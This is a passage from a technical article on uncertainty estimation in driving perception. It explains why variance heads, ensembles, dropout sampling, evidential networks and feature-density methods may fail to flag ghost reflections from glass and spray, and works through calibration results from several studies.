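The raw data may well contain signs of a reflection, such as a return that is too weak for its distance or a few points from the glass itself, but the network may not keep them. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case with two input variables, in which the first determines the average of *y* and the second determines its spread. A network trained only to predict the average can discard the second variable without losing accuracy, and a variance head attached to its last layer then lacks the input it needs to predict the spread. By the same logic, a network that doesn't need to recognize glass to locate pedestrians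 may discard the signs of glass before they reach the variance head.

Jordahn and colleagues reduce this problem by attaching variance heads to the intermediate layers, which usually gave better variances than using the last layer alone. These heads can use information that the last layer has lost, but they must still be trained on examples in which glass coincided with large errors.

### The artifact resembles nothing in the training data

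A cloud of spray or a drop on a lens may produce features that no training example produced. For example, a variance head might compute log *σ*² = *b* + *wh*, where *h* is a feature that responds to diffuse clouds of points. If *h* was zero in every training frame, the loss doesn't depend on *w*, so every value of *w* fits the training data equally well. If *b* gives a standard deviation of 0.15 m in clear air and *h* is 2 in spray, the head predicts a standard deviation of 0.41 m in spray with *w* = 1 and 0.055 m with *w* = −1.

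The value of *w* then depends on whatever else affects the weights. It may keep its random starting value. Many engineers also add a penalty on large weights, which shrinks *w* towards zero because no training example counteracts it. The head then outputs 0.15 m in spray, exactly as in clear air. This penalty can have a large effect even where there is data. *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks*, a 2023 study, trained four networks on the same noisy quadratic curve and changed only the penalty on the variance part. With a strong penalty, the network could not learn how the noise varied, and with none, it failed to learn the curve itself.

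Experiments on small artificial problems confirm that a network's predicted variance does not automatically rise outside the training range. *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (2019) trained a network to fit a noisy wave using inputs between 0 and 10. The network predicted the average almost perfectly in that range, but the variance it predicted was too small there and did not increase outside it, where its predictions were poor.

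A smooth network that predicts both a position and its variance can stay confident as its inputs become less familiar. The output of a smooth classifier cannot jump from "pedestrian" to "background", so it has to give intermediate probabilities near the boundary between them. Jordahn and colleagues point out that a variance head has no such restriction, because the mean and the variance are separate outputs. The predicted position can change smoothly from one place to another while the predicted variance stays small the whole way.

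Kendall and Gal measured the effect on real images by training a network to estimate depth from single outdoor images in the Make3D dataset, then running it on indoor images from NYUv2. The network predicted an average variance of 0.485 on new Make3D images and 0.461 on the indoor ones. When they trained it on only a quarter of the images, the averages were 0.506 on Make3D and 0.388 indoors. They concluded that data uncertainty does not increase for inputs unlike the training data.

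This is good evidence that a complete change of scene need not raise the variance. It isn't quite evidence that the variance was wrong, because Kendall and Gal do not report the depth error on the indoor images, and that error could have been smaller in metres because rooms are smaller than streets. In their pixel classification results, the data uncertainty did rise. A network trained on road scenes had an average entropy of 0.111 on new road scenes and 0.264 on indoor ones. The data uncertainty a network predicts for unfamiliar scenes is therefore better described as unconstrained than as always too small.

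Researchers can constrain the variance by inventing inputs outside the training data and training the network to be uncertain about them. *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (2022) did this on the same kind of noisy wave, and the uncertainty then rose outside the range of the data. This should help with spray if the invented inputs resemble spray. It is much harder to see how it would help with a pedestrian's reflection, since invented inputs close to the reflection would also be close to real people. Ensembles and density estimates are other ways to look for unfamiliar inputs.

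### Ghosts contribute no error to the variance loss

The loss requires an annotated position *y*. In detectors like the one Beemelmanns and colleagues built, training pairs each annotated object with one candidate box. A frame with 40 annotated objects and 900 candidates therefore gives 40 position errors. The other 860 candidates have no position error and only train the class scores, which should be low where there is no object.

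Even a training set full of ghosts would not necessarily teach the variance head anything about them, because it learns only from boxes that belong to real objects. If annotators leave the ghosts unlabeled, the detector may learn to give them low scores, which would be useful, but no ghost adds an 8 m error to the average squared error.

Evaluations usually have the same gap. Feng and colleagues trained camera detectors on BDD100K, a large set of American driving videos, and tested them on KITTI and on a dataset from the company Lyft. For a standard detector with a variance head, average precision for cars and people was 41.1% on BDD100K, 39.2% on KITTI and only 6.0% on Lyft, but the measures of box uncertainty hardly changed between the datasets. Feng and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because they computed these measures only for boxes that overlapped a real object by at least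 70%. The detector failed on most objects in the Lyft dataset, and the calculation excluded those failures.

They also tested whether the stated box uncertainty could separate real detections from false ones. They measured the error rate at the best possible threshold, where 0.5 is no better than chance, and most methods scored close to 0.48. The one clear exception was BayesOD, which merges overlapping candidate boxes statistically instead of keeping only the one with the highest score. According to the same review, an earlier camera detector by Le and colleagues also removed false positives effectively by discarding boxes with high data uncertainty. So box uncertainty can sometimes help indicate whether an object exists, perhaps because candidate boxes around a false object tend to differ in where they place its edges. A pedestrian's reflection has edges as clear as a real pedestrian's,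 so there is little reason to expect the boxes around it to differ much.

### One Gaussian cannot describe two positions

Suppose someone records ghosts and matches each one to the person who caused it. If a pedestrian stands 4 m in front of a glass wall, the ghost appears 8 m from the pedestrian's real position. The sensor's ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 m.

A variance head trained without ghosts outputs a standard deviation of 0.05 m. The ghost is off by 8 m, or 160 standard deviations, so the first term of the loss is 160²/2 = 12,800. In a Gaussian distribution, only about one value in 16,000 falls more than four standard deviations from the mean.

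Next, let 1% of the training examples be ghosts of this kind, and suppose that nothing in the input distinguishes them from the rest. With the predicted position held at the real one, the best variance is

$$0.99 \times 0.05^2 + 0.01 \times (8^2 + 0.05^2) \approx 0.64\ \text{m}^2 ,$$

which is a standard deviation of 0.80 m. The head now outputs 0.80 m for every measurement, sixteen times the correct value for 99% of them, and the ghost is still 10 standard deviations out. If training may also adjust the predicted position, that moves 8 cm towards the ghost and the other figures barely change.

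Changing the ghost's distance doesn't help either. If a share *q* of the examples are ghosts at a distance *D* that is large compared with the noise, the best standard deviation is about *D*√*q*. The ghost therefore lies about 1/√*q* standard deviations out, whatever *D* is. That is 10 standard deviations if ghosts make up 1% of the examples, and 3.2 if they make up 10%.

The wider Gaussian also worsens tracking in ordinary driving. In a Kalman filter whose prediction has a standard deviation of 0.3 m, a measurement with a stated standard deviation of 0.05 m moves the track 97% of the way towards the measurement. With a stated standard deviation of 0.80 m, it moves the track only 12% of the way. The filter would respond slowly to a real pedestrian who starts to cross the road, and would still protect poorly against a ghost.

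The correct description is "99% here and 1% at a point 8 m away, each with a spread of 0.05 m". A network can express this by outputting a mixture of several weighted Gaussians, and Feng and colleagues list both LiDAR and camera detectors that do. The mixture makes the correct description possible, but if the training data contain no ghosts, the best fit either gives the second Gaussian zero weight or puts both Gaussians at the real position.

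### The range-finder model

Roboticists used mixtures for this purpose long before deep learning. *Probabilistic Robotics* (2005), a textbook by Thrun, Burgard and Fox, describes a sensor model for laser and sonar range finders. A robot with a map calculates the distance *z*\* that a beam should measure, and the model gives the probability of the actual reading *z* as a weighted sum of four parts:

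$$p(z) = w_{\text{hit}}\,p_{\text{hit}}(z) + w_{\text{short}}\,p_{\text{short}}(z) + w_{\text{max}}\,p_{\text{max}}(z) + w_{\text{rand}}\,\frac{1}{z_{\text{max}}} .$$

- The "hit" part is a Gaussian around *z*\* for ordinary noise.
- The "short" part covers early returns from things missing from the map, such as people in front of a wall. It decreases exponentially with distance and is zero beyond *z*\*.
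- The "max" part covers beams that never return, which the sensor reports as its maximum range.
- The "random" part spreads its weight evenly over the whole range. The textbook uses it for readings without any other explanation, including phantom sonar readings from signals that bounced off walls.

Fog close to the car would count as an early return. A ghost reflection behind glass appears farther away than the surface that should have stopped the beam, so only the random part of the noise model gives it a reasonable probability.

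For a conventional sensor, a designer uses the physics to choose the form of the noise, measures the same known target many times, and fits the parameters. In *f-Cal*, Bhatt, Mani and colleagues (2022) explain that this is harder with a neural network that processes camera images, because it has too many possible inputs and the training data usually contain only one example of each. They instead add a term to the loss that compares the errors across a batch with the expected distribution. On KITTI object detection, one version reduced the calibration error from 0.304 to 0.162, though average precision fell from 54.5% to 51.9%. The researchers assume that the data in use resemble the training data, so the method isn't meant for new artifacts.

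The range-finder model has an advantage with ghosts only because a designer included a part for unexplained readings. If somebody then fits the weights to clean recordings, the advantage disappears. Let *g*(*z*) be the density from the other three parts together, *u* = 1/*z*<sub>max</sub> the density of the random part, and *w* its weight. The fit maximizes the sum of log[(1 − *w*)*g*(*z<sub>i</sub>*) + *wu*] over the recorded readings, and the derivative of that sum is

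$$\sum_i \frac{u-g(z_i)}{(1-w)\,g(z_i)+w\,u} .$$

With a range of 100 m, the random part of the model has a density *u* of 0.01 per metre. A "hit" Gaussian with 0.05 m noise reaches about 8 per metre at its centre and stays above 0.01 out to 18 cm on either side. If every recorded reading lies within those 18 cm, the Gaussian gives each one a higher density than the random part does, so a smaller random weight *w* always fits better and the best value is zero. The usual fitting procedure approaches zero quickly. At each step, it estimates the probability that each reading came from the random part and uses the average as the new weight. Starting from 10%, the weight falls to about 0.04% in the first step, and each later step divides it by more than 200.

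An engineer can prevent this by fixing the random weight at, say, 1% regardless of the data. The density at the ghost is then at least 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per metre, so its negative logarithm is at most about 9.2 nats (units of the natural logarithm). The table compares this floor with the alternatives, and its middle column gives the average extra loss for an ordinary reading, relative to a Gaussian of the correct width. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, and Kendall and Gal preferred it in their experiments because it usually gave better results for images.

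| Noise model | Extra loss for an ordinary reading (nats) | Loss for the 8 m ghost (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian, 0.05 m | 0 | about 12,800 |
| Gaussian widened to 0.80 m | 2.28 | about 50 |
| Laplace, 0.05 m | 0.06 | about 224 |
| Gaussian, 0.05 m, with a fixed 1% floor over 100 m | 0.01 | about 9.2 |

The 1% floor has almost no effect on ordinary readings and greatly limits the harm from a single stray reading. But the engineer chooses the 1% by judgement, and it may be far too low beside a glass façade. The floor also treats all wrong positions as equally likely, although a ghost always appears at the mirror image of the real object's position.

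The ghost's persistence across frames is a bigger problem. A reading at the ghost's position is still up to 79,000 times more likely if an object is there than if the reading is random. A filter that treats ten frames as independent multiplies ten such factors and assigns the object a probability of almost 1. But the glass causes all ten readings, so together they should count for little more than one.

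### When the training data contain a few artifacts

Fixing this requires training data that includes some artifacts, with correct positions for the real objects. Even then, a model trained with the Gaussian loss can learn poorly from rare and difficult examples.

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, traced the problem to the gradient, which determines how strongly each example changes the network. For the predicted position it is

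$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^2} .$$

If the network predicts a standard deviation of 0.15 m in clear air and 1 m in spray, an error of a given size has 44 times as much influence on training in clear air. The network can reduce its loss in spray by predicting a large variance, after which training does little to improve its position estimates there. As the fit in clear air improves, the predicted variance there shrinks and the imbalance grows.

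Seitzer and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple sine wave and very little noise. A network trained with ordinary squared error learned the wave in about 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian loss, the network still fitted part of the wave badly after 10 million. In a more realistic task, predicting how an object moves when something pushes it, the network gave high uncertainty to a fraction of the examples and practically ignored them, although these were the most important ones, in which objects interacted. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) found a similar failure, in which the usual method quickly fitted most of the data but left a very large error at a single isolated training point.

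Seitzer and colleagues propose a remedy called β-NLL, which multiplies each example's loss by *σ*<sup>2β</sup> and treats that factor as a constant when computing the gradient. Setting β = 0 gives the original loss, while β = 1 gives every example equal influence on the predicted position. They generally got the best compromise with β = 0.5, which would reduce the factor of 44 in the spray example to 6.7.

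More recent work suggests that the problem may be less general than it seemed. Jordahn and colleagues got good results from many existing methods, including the plain Gaussian loss, by training until the predicted averages stopped improving and then using separate data to correct the scale of the variances. They suspect that researchers often stopped training too early. Their experiments covered molecules, photographs of faces and tabular data, but not driving or rare sensor artifacts, so they don't rule out the failure that Seitzer and colleagues described.

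They did confirm that a large network can predict variances that are far too small. Such a network can fit its training examples almost perfectly, noise included, so the training errors approach zero, and so does the variance that best fits them. The network often still ranked its predictions correctly from more to less certain. The variances can be corrected by fitting or rescaling them on held-out data, which the network did not use to learn its predictions. On one molecular task, 200 held-out examples, or about 0.2% of the size of the training set, were enough for their method to beat networks trained in the usual way.

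Held-out data normally come from the same drives as the training data, so testing on them measures only how well the network handles new frames of the same kind. If no drive passed a glass wall, neither set contains the ghost objects that glass reflections create.

### What a variance head can detect

A new artifact sometimes resembles damage that is already in the training data. For example, a head that has learned to predict a large variance for distant cars with few laser points may also do so when fog or rain removes points from a nearby car, even if its training data contained no foggy frames.

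Feng and colleagues found that detectors use cues such as distance and occlusion to estimate uncertainty. For cars, predicted box uncertainty had a correlation with distance of 0.55 in a LiDAR detector and 0.09 in a camera detector. Its correlation with occlusion was 0.13 for LiDAR and 0.49 for the camera. Kendall and Gal noticed higher predicted variance on reflective surfaces, at large depths and along the edges of objects. They based this on example images rather than a measurement, and reflective surfaces were presumably common in the training images. Still, it shows that a variance head can learn to associate reflections with error if the training data include reflections.

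Results from Beemelmanns and colleagues suggest that these cues carry over to simulated damage. They compared the variance head with a simple formula that calculates variance from the object's class and distance alone. On ordinary LiDAR recordings, the two had about the same miscalibration area for box centres, but on the damaged copies the formula's area rose to 9.9%, compared with 6.4% for the head. For the camera detector, the formula's area rose from 2.4% to 7.4% and the head's from 4.4% to 5.1%. Snow or a brighter image degrades the data without changing the object's distance, so the formula's variance doesn't increase. The head's calibration worsened much less, probably because some of its inputs did change, although this measure leaves out false detections.

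A ghost behind glass may also trigger a cue of this kind. Some of its weak returns may fall below the sensor's threshold and leave gaps in the shape. A variance head could then output a standard deviation of 0.5 m instead of 0.05 m, as it would for a distant pedestrian. The tracker would give the ghost less weight, but an 8 m offset would still be 16 standard deviations.

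## Whether ensembles and density estimates notice unfamiliar data

A variance head estimates measurement noise, and nothing in its training makes it respond to data unlike the training data. Researchers try to detect such data with methods that estimate model uncertainty, mainly ensembles, dropout sampling, evidential outputs and density estimates. All of these methods can react to fog or darkness, but each relies on an assumption about how networks behave on unfamiliar data, and a reflected pedestrian may violate all of these assumptions.

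### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same data from different random starting weights. Each network produces its own boxes for every frame, so software has to work out which boxes belong to the same object. *GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for camera images. The software takes the boxes one by one and adds each to an existing group if the class matches and the boxes overlap enough. The average of each group becomes the final box, and the spread within the group becomes the position uncertainty.

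If each of *M* networks also has a variance head, the combined variance for one coordinate is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2 ,$$

where *μ̄* is the average predicted position. The average of the stated variances covers data uncertainty, and the disagreement about position covers model uncertainty. Suppose five networks each state a standard deviation of 0.15 m for the rear edge of a car in spray, but place that edge at 10.0, 10.5, 11.0, 11.5 and 12.0 m. The combined standard deviation is 0.72 m, and nearly all of it comes from the disagreement.

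Using an ensemble to detect unfamiliar data assumes that training makes its networks agree on familiar inputs but lets them differ on others. This is plausible when a sensor artifact activates a feature that no training example activated, because each network has a different random starting weight on that feature. But a penalty on large weights removes this difference, so the networks agree on the artifact too.

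Networks also agree if they have all learned the same wrong rule. If all five learned from the training data that a dense cluster of points attached to a car is part of the car, all five may include a 2 m trail of spray in the box. They then share the 2 m error, and the combined standard deviation stays at 0.15 m. Likewise, if all five networks give the ghost pedestrian a score of 0.92, its total uncertainty under the entropy definition is 0.40 bits and its model uncertainty is zero.

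Much of the case for ensembles comes from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), an early comparison by Google researchers. They trained image classifiers and tested them on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion at five levels each. The methods had similarly low calibration errors with mild distortion, but ensembles had the lowest with strong distortion. Five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles. Doubling the size of a single network did not have the same effect, so the advantage didn't come only from having more weights.

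Results on completely unfamiliar images were less consistent. When classifiers trained on handwritten digits received images from a dataset without digits, most of the methods gave confident answers. Ensembles of classifiers trained on small photographs did become uncertain about images from a different dataset. Each image in these tests also had only one label, so the tests didn't require matching boxes from different networks.

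### Dropout sampling

An ensemble of six networks needs about six times as much computation as one network. Dropout sampling trains and stores only one network, but it doesn't save time because it runs each frame through that network several times. Many networks are already trained with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units in each pass. Dropout sampling keeps dropout on during use and treats the outputs of the repeated passes as if they came from an ensemble.

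A single output layer shows what this measures. Let the output be the sum of *w<sub>i</sub>h<sub>i</sub>*, where *h<sub>i</sub>* is the activation of unit *i* and *w<sub>i</sub>* its weight. Each unit is off with probability *p*, and the remaining ones count 1/(1 − *p*) times as much to keep the average the same. The variance of the output is then

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2 h_i^2 .$$

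The method assumes that unfamiliar inputs make the output more sensitive to missing units. That may happen, but the formula includes only weights and activations, not the number of training examples that resembled the input. A feature with a weight of zero adds nothing to the variance, however strongly spray activates it. A familiar object with large activations can produce more variance than an unfamiliar one with small activations.

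The choice of layers that use dropout also matters. In *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024) tested this on cut-out images of road users, signs and traffic lights. Dropout worked best in the layers that represent simple image features for rain, and in the last layers for fog and unusual objects. An engineer would therefore need to know which kind of unfamiliar data to expect before choosing the layers. With well-chosen layers, dropout came close to an ensemble with less computation.

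### Evidential outputs

An evidential network states in a single pass both which class it prefers and how much support it has for any class. For *K* classes it outputs amounts of evidence *e<sub>k</sub>* that cannot be negative, and these set the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible class probabilities:

$$\alpha_k = 1 + e_k, \qquad \bar p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\sum_j \alpha_j}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{\sum_j \alpha_j}.$$

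The vacuity *u* is 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence accumulates. With three classes and *α* = (100, 1, 1), the vacuity is 0.03. With *α* = (50, 50, 1) it is also 0.03, although the evidence is split evenly between two classes. In *Invascal*, Turacan, Reichert and colleagues (2026) use a similar example to argue that vacuity should be read together with the entropy of the average probabilities, which is high in the second case.

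Evidential networks rely on evidence falling towards zero when the input lacks the patterns they learned. Training doesn't guarantee this, because the loss covers only the training inputs. Turacan and colleagues show a LiDAR scene in which two of five networks, one ordinary and one evidential, mislabeled an object as a motorcycle and reported low uncertainty.

Evidential training can also make a network worse at its main task. Turacan and colleagues trained networks to assign a class to every LiDAR point and measured the overlap between predicted and true points for each class. On one dataset, an ordinary network scored 63.7% for people, but one trained with a common evidential loss scored 3.7%. The evidential network still had the lower calibration error, 2.5% against 6.0%. People account for very few of the points, so a network can miss almost all of them and still have well-calibrated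 scores on average. The evidential network did worse on a second measure, which compares accuracy with the entropy of the whole prediction. Its error was 10.5%, against 6.0% for the ordinary network.

Their own method estimates the class probabilities and the amount of evidence separately. One output gives ordinary class probabilities *π<sub>k</sub>*, a second gives a strength *s*, and the evidence for class *k* is *sπ<sub>k</sub>*. With three classes and a *π* of 0.90 for a pedestrian, the final probability of a pedestrian is 0.48 when *s* is 1 and 0.85 when *s* is 30. The method's accuracy stayed close to that of the ordinary network in most of their tests.

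The strength output, *s*, has the same limitation as a variance head. The training target for *s*/(*K* + *s*) is the probability the network assigned to the correct class, capped at 0.99. The best value for this ratio is the average target over similar training examples. If the network classified ordinary pedestrians well in training, the strength is high for them and for anything with the same features.

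Hammam also uses the sum of the Dirichlet parameters to recognize unfamiliar objects in camera images, combining it with a module that adds controlled randomness to the network's intermediate layers. Hammam reports that the combined system identifies such objects effectively. The thesis covers gaps in the network's knowledge, such as object types missing from its training data, and excludes uncertainty from sensor and environmental noise. Recognizing an unfamiliar object, such as a new kind of trailer, does not show that the system would also recognize the reflection of a familiar one, such as a person.

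### Density of internal features

Density methods measure familiarity more directly. They record the network's internal features for each training object, fit a probability density to them, and treat a new object as unfamiliar if its features lie where the density is low.

*Query2Uncertainty*, by Beemelmanns and colleagues, proposes a method that uses the vector of 256 numbers from which a detector calculates each candidate's class and box. The researchers ran the detector on its training data and kept the vectors of candidates that matched a real object. They fitted a density to each class with a normalizing flow, a network that reshapes a simple Gaussian to match the data while keeping the density computable. For a new candidate, they add up the class densities, weighted by how common each class is, and take the logarithm. They then rescale the result so that 0 marks the lowest 0.1% of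 the training values and 1 the highest 0.1%.

Everything below the 0.1% mark counts as 0, so a slightly unusual car and a completely unfamiliar cloud can get the same familiarity value. In tests with increasingly bright images, the density values moved steadily away from those of ordinary images, so the method does detect at least some kinds of damage.

Fitting a density to a detector's features assumes that unfamiliar data produce unfamiliar features. But the detector was trained to find objects. It may map spray and a car to the same features if training never required it to distinguish them, and a density fitted to those features cannot separate the two.

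Density can also be high where no training example lies. In a Gaussian with 256 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, nearly all samples lie between 14 and 18 units from the centre, but the logarithm of the density is about 128 higher at the centre than at a typical sample. If thick fog moved all of an object's features close to their average values, the object would look extremely familiar under a density of this shape. Real features aren't distributed this simply, but the example shows that in many dimensions a point can have high density without being similar to a training example.

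### Correcting scores after training

Beemelmanns and colleagues use density to adjust post-hoc calibration rather than to flag unfamiliar data. Post-hoc calibration corrects a trained network's outputs using held-out examples. The simplest form is temperature scaling, which converts a score *p* to its log-odds ℓ = log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], divides by a constant *T*, and converts the result back. Platt scaling also adds a constant shift. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases.

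Suppose only 80% of held-out detections with a score of 0.92 are real. A temperature of 1.76 changes 0.92 to 0.80, which is correct for drives like the held-out ones. If spray reduces the share of these detections that are real to 50%, the corrected score is still 0.80. These corrections never reverse the order of two detections in the same class, so a ghost pedestrian that starts with a higher score than a real one can't end up with a lower score.

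Density makes it possible to correct two equal scores differently. For temperature scaling, the new temperature is

$$T(z) = T\,[\,1+\gamma\tanh(s\,z)\,],$$

where *z* states how far the object's familiarity lies from the average of the held-out objects, in standard deviations. The constant *s* determines how strongly the correction responds, and *γ* limits it. The researchers chose *γ* = 0.2 for scores, so the temperature can change by at most 20%. With *T* = 1, the largest possible reduction changes a score of 0.92 to 0.88. For position variances, the limit is 15% in the LiDAR detector and 30% in the camera detector. A stated standard deviation of 0.15 m can therefore grow only to 0.16 or 0.17 m, which is far too little for an 8 m error.

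The limits prevent a single strange value from causing a huge correction, but they don't seem to be the main obstacle, since doubling *γ* to 0.4 changed the average calibration error for scores under simulated damage by less than 0.3 percentage points. A more likely obstacle is that *s* comes from held-out recordings of ordinary drives. These show how errors vary with small differences in familiarity, but not how often the detector is wrong in heavy snow.

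### Results on nuScenes

Beemelmanns and colleagues tested the method with one camera detector and one LiDAR detector, both trained on nuScenes. They fitted the corrections on 40% of the validation recordings and tested on the other 60%. They created the shifted conditions by simulating damage such as snow, fog and missing laser beams at three severity levels. The table gives the detection calibration error, averaged over several score thresholds.

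| Correction | LiDAR, ordinary | LiDAR, damaged | Camera, ordinary | Camera, damaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.5% | 22.5% | 8.6% | 13.0% |
| Platt scaling, same for all classes | 10.1% | 15.8% | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Platt scaling for each class | 2.3% | 7.0% | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| Density-aware Platt scaling for each class | 2.2% | 6.8% | 3.9% | 7.8% |

Calibrating the LiDAR detector with class-by-class Platt scaling kept its error on damaged data at less than a third of the uncorrected figure. The scaling reduced the error by 15.5 percentage points on damaged data, compared with 13.2 on ordinary data. Most of the detector's overconfidence seems to have been present in good conditions too, and a fixed correction removes that part in any conditions. Beemelmanns and colleagues write that calibrated scores came close to uncalibrated ones under damage, which describes the camera detector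 with one correction for all classes but not the LiDAR detector with class-by-class scaling.

Damage still tripled the error of the calibrated LiDAR scores, from 2.3% to 7.0%, and using density removed only 0.26 points of that 4.7-point increase, or about 6%. In snow, density-aware Platt scaling did slightly worse than the plain version on both detectors. On the camera, it also did slightly worse in fog, motion blur and excessive brightness, and its whole average gain came from darkness, where the error fell from 8.9% to 7.0%. Density-aware isotonic regression raised the LiDAR error in snow from 7.4% to 9.0%.

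Density helped more when the change was a new city. The researchers trained and calibrated the camera detector on recordings from Boston and tested it in Singapore. Isotonic regression gave a calibration error of 5.1%, and its density-aware version gave 3.6%. The images from both cities were real and undamaged, so the test is good evidence that density can improve calibration in unfamiliar surroundings, but it doesn't directly apply to sensor artifacts.

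For box positions, using density estimates removed about a third of the miscalibration added by damaged data. The miscalibration area of the LiDAR detector with class-by-class temperature scaling rose from 1.5% to 5.3%, while the density-aware version limited it to 4.0%. In simulated snow, the density-aware version reduced the area from 4.5% to 2.2%. But when the damage misaligned the data in space, it increased the area from 7.6% to 8.9%. This exception is particularly relevant because misaligned data can look normal object by object while every position is wrong.

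These position figures exclude ghosts and other false detections, so the improvement in snow applies only to real objects whose boxes were within 2 m of the correct position.

The ensembles did badly on ordinary LiDAR recordings. Beemelmanns and colleagues trained six networks of each type and ran six passes with dropout. The ensemble's calibration error for scores was 16.0%, compared with 15.5% for the single uncorrected network, and its average precision fell from 54.5% to 50.8%. Its miscalibration area for positions was 23.1%, compared with 4.7% for the variance head and 31.6% for dropout.

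The researchers attribute the poor position results to the merging step, which they say fails in crowded scenes. Traffic cones and barriers in nuScenes are small and often stand close together, so the software combines boxes that belong to different objects. The researchers tried several ways of grouping boxes and as many as twelve networks without solving the problem. The variance calculation may also contribute. As described, it uses only the spread of the predicted boxes. If so, the ensemble's variance leaves out the data uncertainty that a variance head estimates, and it should be too small wherever the networks agree.

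The merging step also deletes every box that only one network found. That removes many chance errors, but it discards the cases where the networks disagree most. In fog, the deleted box could contain a pedestrian whom five of six networks missed.

These results don't show whether ensembles help in bad weather. The researchers compared ensembles with the other methods only on ordinary recordings, and neither the article nor its appendix reports ensemble or dropout results on the damaged data.

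### Measurements in fog and rain

Yang and colleagues tested ensembles on camera images of German and other European streets. They used Cityscapes, which was recorded in good conditions, and Foggy Cityscapes, which adds computer-generated fog to the same kind of images. They write that full ensembles give high-quality estimates of position uncertainty, and object mainly to the memory and time that ensembles need. Their assessment is much more favorable than the one from nuScenes, probably in part because the flat image boxes they compared overlap more readily than small boxes in 3D space and so are easier to merge.

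One kind of ensemble needs less computation because it runs several independent sets of candidates through only the last part of a single network. It performs about as well as dropout sampling, and a combination of the two outperformed a full ensemble on several measures. But all the sets use the same extracted image features, so if the shared part of the network turns a reflection into the features of a pedestrian, every set starts from the same mistake.

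The fog in Foggy Cityscapes is also simpler than real fog. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), the simulation applies homogeneous fog to clear images. The same article notes that real test sets remain small; Foggy Driving, for example, has 101 images. With so few, researchers can hardly measure calibration separately for each class and range of scores.

Diet and colleagues assembled a broader test from public driving datasets, including real bad weather as well as simulated rain and fog. In heavy rain, classification accuracy could fall below 80% and the average error in box coordinates could exceed 10 pixels. Heavy rain harmed classification more than position, while heavy fog harmed position more. A single figure for "uncertainty in bad weather" would therefore be wrong for at least one of the two outputs. Diet and colleagues also found that the quality of the confidence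 estimates can degrade significantly along with accuracy. Their images are cut-outs of objects, so the test is unsuitable for measuring how many false objects a detector reports in an empty scene.

Turacan and colleagues studied LiDAR in real rain using Panoptic-CUDAL, a dataset recorded on rural roads in Australia. An ordinary network had a calibration error of 4.8%. Temperature scaling reduced this to 3.7%, dropout sampling with 50 passes to 3.9%, and their evidential method to 2.8%. The evidential method processed 65 frames per second on a powerful graphics card, while dropout sampling processed 3.6, which is too slow for a LiDAR that records ten frames per second.

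The averages don't reflect how poorly the methods did on people, who again make up a tiny share of the points. The calibration error for points labeled as people was 62.9% with the ordinary network and 54.2% with the best method, so no method gave a usable confidence for them. The networks also appear to have been trained on rainy recordings from the same dataset. If so, the results measure how well each method handles familiar rain, and a car whose network wasn't trained on heavy rain may do worse.

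### The mirrored pedestrian

Spray, fog and darkness change the data in ways that a network's features might retain, but a mirrored pedestrian may produce the same features as a real one at the same distance. If so, ensemble members would agree, dropout would cause no more variation than usual, the evidence would be high, and the density estimate would classify the reflection as familiar. This is an inference from how the methods work. The damage in Beemelmanns and colleagues' tests includes no reflected objects, so their results can't confirm or refute it.

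Their density estimate may raise the score of such a ghost. It models the features of candidates that matched real objects, so it measures how closely something resembles a real pedestrian. If the correction lowers the scores of unfamiliar objects, it also raises the scores of objects that are more familiar than average. With *T* = 1 and *γ* = 0.2, a ghost's score could rise from 0.92 to as much as 0.95.

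A density estimate may still flag a reflection because of its surroundings. The network combines information from the whole scene, so a candidate's features depend on what is around it as well as its shape. A reflected person who appears 3 m behind a façade, with a few laser returns from the glass in front, may be an unusual combination and get a low density. But real people also stand behind shop windows, and LiDAR can detect them through the glass, so a density that marks everyone behind glass as unfamiliar would also reduce confidence in a real customer about to walk out of the door.

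Labeled ghosts like those that Ikeda and colleagues recorded would allow a more direct comparison. Let *q*<sub>ghost</sub>(*z*) and *q*<sub>real</sub>(*z*) be the densities of a feature vector *z* for ghosts and real pedestrians, and let *ρ* be the share of ghosts among all detected pedestrians. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a detection is a ghost is

$$P(\text{ghost}\mid z) = \frac{\rho\, q_{\text{ghost}}(z)}{\rho\, q_{\text{ghost}}(z) + (1-\rho)\, q_{\text{real}}(z)} .$$

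If 1% of detected pedestrians are ghosts, and a faint sign of glass in the features makes *z* five times as likely for a ghost as for a real pedestrian, the probability that the detection is a ghost rises from 1% to 4.8%. If *z* has the same density for ghosts and real pedestrians, the probability stays at 1% no matter how many ghosts the training data contain. A network could do better only with information that these features lack, such as the raw brightness of the returns or the position of the glass.

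## How a wrong error estimate spreads through fusion and tracking

Suppose a car is 40 m ahead on a wet motorway. The camera measures 40 m with a standard deviation of 2 m. The LiDAR measures 12 m because its pulses reflect off a cloud of spray between the two cars. Its noise model was trained on recordings made in clear air and still outputs a standard deviation of 0.1 m. Software combines the two readings into one distance, and the result depends on their estimated standard deviations.

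### Weighting readings by their stated error

The standard method, inverse-variance fusion, weights each reading by one over its variance:

$$\hat x = \frac{z_c/\sigma_c^2 + z_l/\sigma_l^2}{1/\sigma_c^2 + 1/\sigma_l^2}, \qquad \frac{1}{\hat\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_c^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_l^2}.$$

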